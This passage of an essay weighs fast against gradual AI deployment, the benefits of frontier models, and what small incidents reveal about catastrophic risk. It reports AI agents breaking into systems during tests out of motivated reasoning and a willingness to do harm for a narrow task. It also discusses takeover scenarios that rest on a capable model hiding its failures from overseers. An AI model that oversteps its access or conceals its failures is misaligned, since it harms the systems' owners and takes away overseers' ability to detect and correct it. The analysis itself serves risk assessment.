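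A defender of fast deployment can reply that GPT-4o was once a frontier model, and that a habit of delay would have made Nairobi's clinics wait for it. Good studies take a year or two, so they can't yet show the benefits of this year's models. This is a fair reply, but it also means that developers must justify each new model with a forecast of its benefits, while the measured benefits all come from earlier models.

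Some newer results probably did need very capable models. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes Claude designing new protein binders, small proteins that attach to a target, as many medicines do. Designing binders usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target, but it is only an early step towards a drug. Computer security is a stronger example. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and selected organisations used Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, found 10,000 critical ones in a month.

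Glasswing is also evidence that a general release is unnecessary, because most of the benefit came from giving the model to a limited number of defenders. A limited release still carries some risk, though, since the contractors accessed Mythos Preview without permission.

### Does gradual deployment teach?

Developers often argue that releasing models step by step is a safety measure, because each release reveals problems while they are still small. ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI's statement that it uses "real-world feedback to help make our AI safer and more helpful", but notes that the company's page doesn't explain how.

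*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared information with the authorities and other companies. Nobody could have designed all of those safeguards in advance, because real criminals try things that testers don't think of. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, all the cases involved models below Anthropic's most capable class, which suggests that developers can learn a lot about misuse without releasing their strongest systems widely.

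Disclosure has also improved. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first but changed his mind, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad as these and hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them all. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that looks for its failures and publishes them will seem more dangerous than one that does neither, so the number of known incidents is a poor way to compare developers.

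The main objection to this optimistic reading is timing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 while the filters were off, so it learned the lesson from the first release only after at least three more. Anthropic also partly blamed the break-ins on its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models but had not fixed them.

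The corrections have also tended to go upward. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts two of the four risk categories that moved up and none that moved down. If estimates are unbiased, new evidence should lower them about as often as it raises them. Two changes are too few to prove a bias, and models had become more capable in the meantime, which would raise the risk even if the first estimates were perfect. Anthropic also said that its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating for misalignment, and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. The biological correction is harder to excuse because it applied to the same models over the same period.

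On balance, developers do seem to learn about frequent, visible problems such as fraud from gradual deployment, provided they keep records and wait for the lessons before moving on. But Anthropic went 11 months without learning of the missing filters, because nobody was looking. Learning this way also uses the public as test subjects, so a company that relies on it has a stronger duty to tell people what it has found, as medical researchers must.

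### From small incidents to catastrophe

Small accidents and large ones often have different causes, so it is not safe to treat the incidents as a small-scale version of a takeover, or the lack of serious damage as a sign that a takeover is unlikely. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that the company had relied on its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. That rate mostly reflected slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with the risk of a tower full of fuel overflowing.

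Similarly, fraud and clumsy break-ins may be weak evidence about whether a much more capable model could escape human control. The takeover scenarios that worry people most depend on concealment, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four break-in cases. The record also contains only the failures that somebody noticed, so it is least informative about failures a capable system would hide.

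Suppose an optimist thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% a year and a pessimist thinks it is 5%. If both expected agents to break into a few systems during tests, the break-ins give neither a reason to change their mind. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence about who is right, just as the safe outcome of the Trinity test was weak evidence about a small risk.

Small incidents can still change a risk estimate indirectly, by showing how reliable the reasoning behind it is. Suppose a developer's safety argument implies a one-in-a-million risk if it is sound, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it isn't. With a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, the total risk is about 1 in 91,000. If the developer then discovers that a filter it was relying on had been off for most of a year, and the chance that the argument is unsound rises to 10%, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000.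 That is about nine times higher, although nobody was hurt and the model hasn't changed.
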